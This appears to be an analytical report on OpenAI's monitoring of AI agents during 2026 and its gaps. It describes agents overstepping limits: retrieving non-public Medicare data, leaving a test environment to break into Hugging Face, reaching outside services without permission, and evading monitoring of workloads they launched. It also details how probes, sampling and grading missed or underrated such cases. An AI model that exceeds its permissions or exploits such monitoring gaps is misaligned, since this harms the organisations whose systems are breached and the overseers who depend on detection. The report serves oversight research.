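On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The company has said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

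The timeline contains no alarm in the nearly eight weeks between the access and its discovery. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a company statement that the agent was an experimental model for internal use, running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The OpenAI technical report says chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, so the run was probably outside the monitoring described in March. Neither account states whether any other monitor scored it.

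This doesn't contradict the March record, which covered earlier months and different traffic, but it shows how little readers can infer from that record about OpenAI's agents in general. The Australian government's own defences also missed the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

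OpenAI found the case by going back through stored activity. In August, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had told Fortune (2026) that he wasn't sure why leading developers did not already analyse their agents' logs. By October, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That period includes most of the five months in the March record, so months that look clean for coding could turn out to contain incidents in testing.

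Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a blog post that relies on the Guardian's reporting. This is a different kind of clean record, and its strength depends on how many transcripts the review covered and how reliably it would have recognised such an interaction.

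Outsiders sometimes find AI activity without relying on the developer's monitor. Independent researchers reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where the agents exchanged messages for about two months. According to Fortune (2026), about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

### The alarms before the Hugging Face break-in

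In the Hugging Face case, alarms did sound. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents left their test environment to look for solutions to the tasks, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The technical report by OpenAI describes three alarms:

| Date | Alarm | Response |
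|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool noticed unusual network activity | Staff traced it to the cyberattack test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring reported trouble after an internal service failed | Staff took the service offline and added protections; cyberattack tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool noticed unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

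An internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The report's chronology lists no alarm during the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the alarm that led OpenAI to its own agents.

All three alarms came from tools that watch networks and infrastructure, not from a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. The alarm on 27 June was correct, and the people who received it investigated, identified its source, and judged that the test could continue. They probably found a harmless explanation easy to accept because a test that asks agents to attack software will produce suspicious activity even when everything goes to plan. A log that counted only the alarms that led staff to stop something would omit this one.

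Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It attributes the failure to where it had focused its monitoring, weaknesses in its security controls and poor coordination between teams. It does not say that anyone had raised a threshold or narrowed a monitor's scope because of false alarms, so the case is evidence about monitoring coverage and human judgement rather than tuning.

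### Wider coverage and a new rule for doubtful alarms

After the break-in, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in every workload that connects a model to tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring now covers all frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by reward), all evaluations of frontier models and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

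OpenAI also now expects the teams called to an alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have made the 27 June alarm harder to set aside. It also means that a false alarm can halt an experiment when the teams can't rule it out in time. Researchers whose work keeps stopping will have a stronger reason to ask for a higher threshold.

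OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is one incident, and the people who improved the monitoring already knew what had happened in it. OpenAI's tests of its monitoring for long agent sessions have a similar limit. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI based these adversarial tests on incidents from real use. Such tests best measure how well a monitor catches problems that have already occurred.

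On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and the monitor flagged it within about 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found some that the monitor had rated as less severe than expected. In some assessments, the monitor had treated the agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that it never reached the outside service, although its requests had gone out.

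A record limited to the most severe alerts would have left out the cases that were graded too low. The March record for the highest grade depends on the same kind of grading by an earlier monitor.

OpenAI's monitoring coverage was still incomplete in October. The company disclosed that it had not always enforced monitoring on workloads its own agents launched, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

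### Sampling what the probes let through

On 29 October, OpenAI described a four-layer monitoring system whose first layer is closer to an anomaly detector than the March monitor was. This layer uses activation probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms as a result. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly gave missed attacks more weight when they set the thresholds for their Gemini probes.

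OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to the next layer, where an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. This builds below-threshold testing into the system but adds little to detection directly. If the probes catch 46% of dangerous cases, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer to just under 49%.

The sample is much more useful against shared misses. Suppose the probes can never detect a certain mechanism, and the prior probability of danger is 10%. Each time the mechanism acts, it still has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, whatever score the probes gave it. If the later layers recognise every case they receive, the probability of danger falls to 7.9% after five occasions with no detection and to 0.5% after 60. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss. Three dangerous cases in the sample would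 suggest about 60 in all the activity that passed the probes.

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes raise too many false alarms on this traffic or that they detect too little in it. The AI reviewer still checks the traffic, so skipping the probes does not reduce coverage the way excluding the traffic from monitoring would.

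The table compares the March record, as Tarre reports it, with OpenAI's later disclosures.

| Item | March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm criteria | Conflict with the user's intent or company rules; exact instructions not given | Signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and evasion of safeguards, among others |
| Changes to the monitor | Refers to a latest version; dates and effects not given | Chain-of-thought monitoring extended to training and evaluation; probes designed to accept some false alarms |
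| False alarms | About 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests; no rate given | Staff expected to pause activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false |
| Sensitivity | Perfect score on a sabotage test, number of attempts not given; not measured on real traffic | Early alert in a replay of the July incident; some cases found in September graded too low |
| Severity cut-off | Highest grade includes coherent scheming; boundary not given | Most severe alerts include violations of a critical security boundary |
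| Traffic covered | More than 99.9% of internal coding | Internal Codex use, frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations; goal of all workloads with tools |
| Review of cases that raised no alarm | Comparison with employee reports, number not given | Random 5% of activity that passes the probes; retrospective review of past runs |
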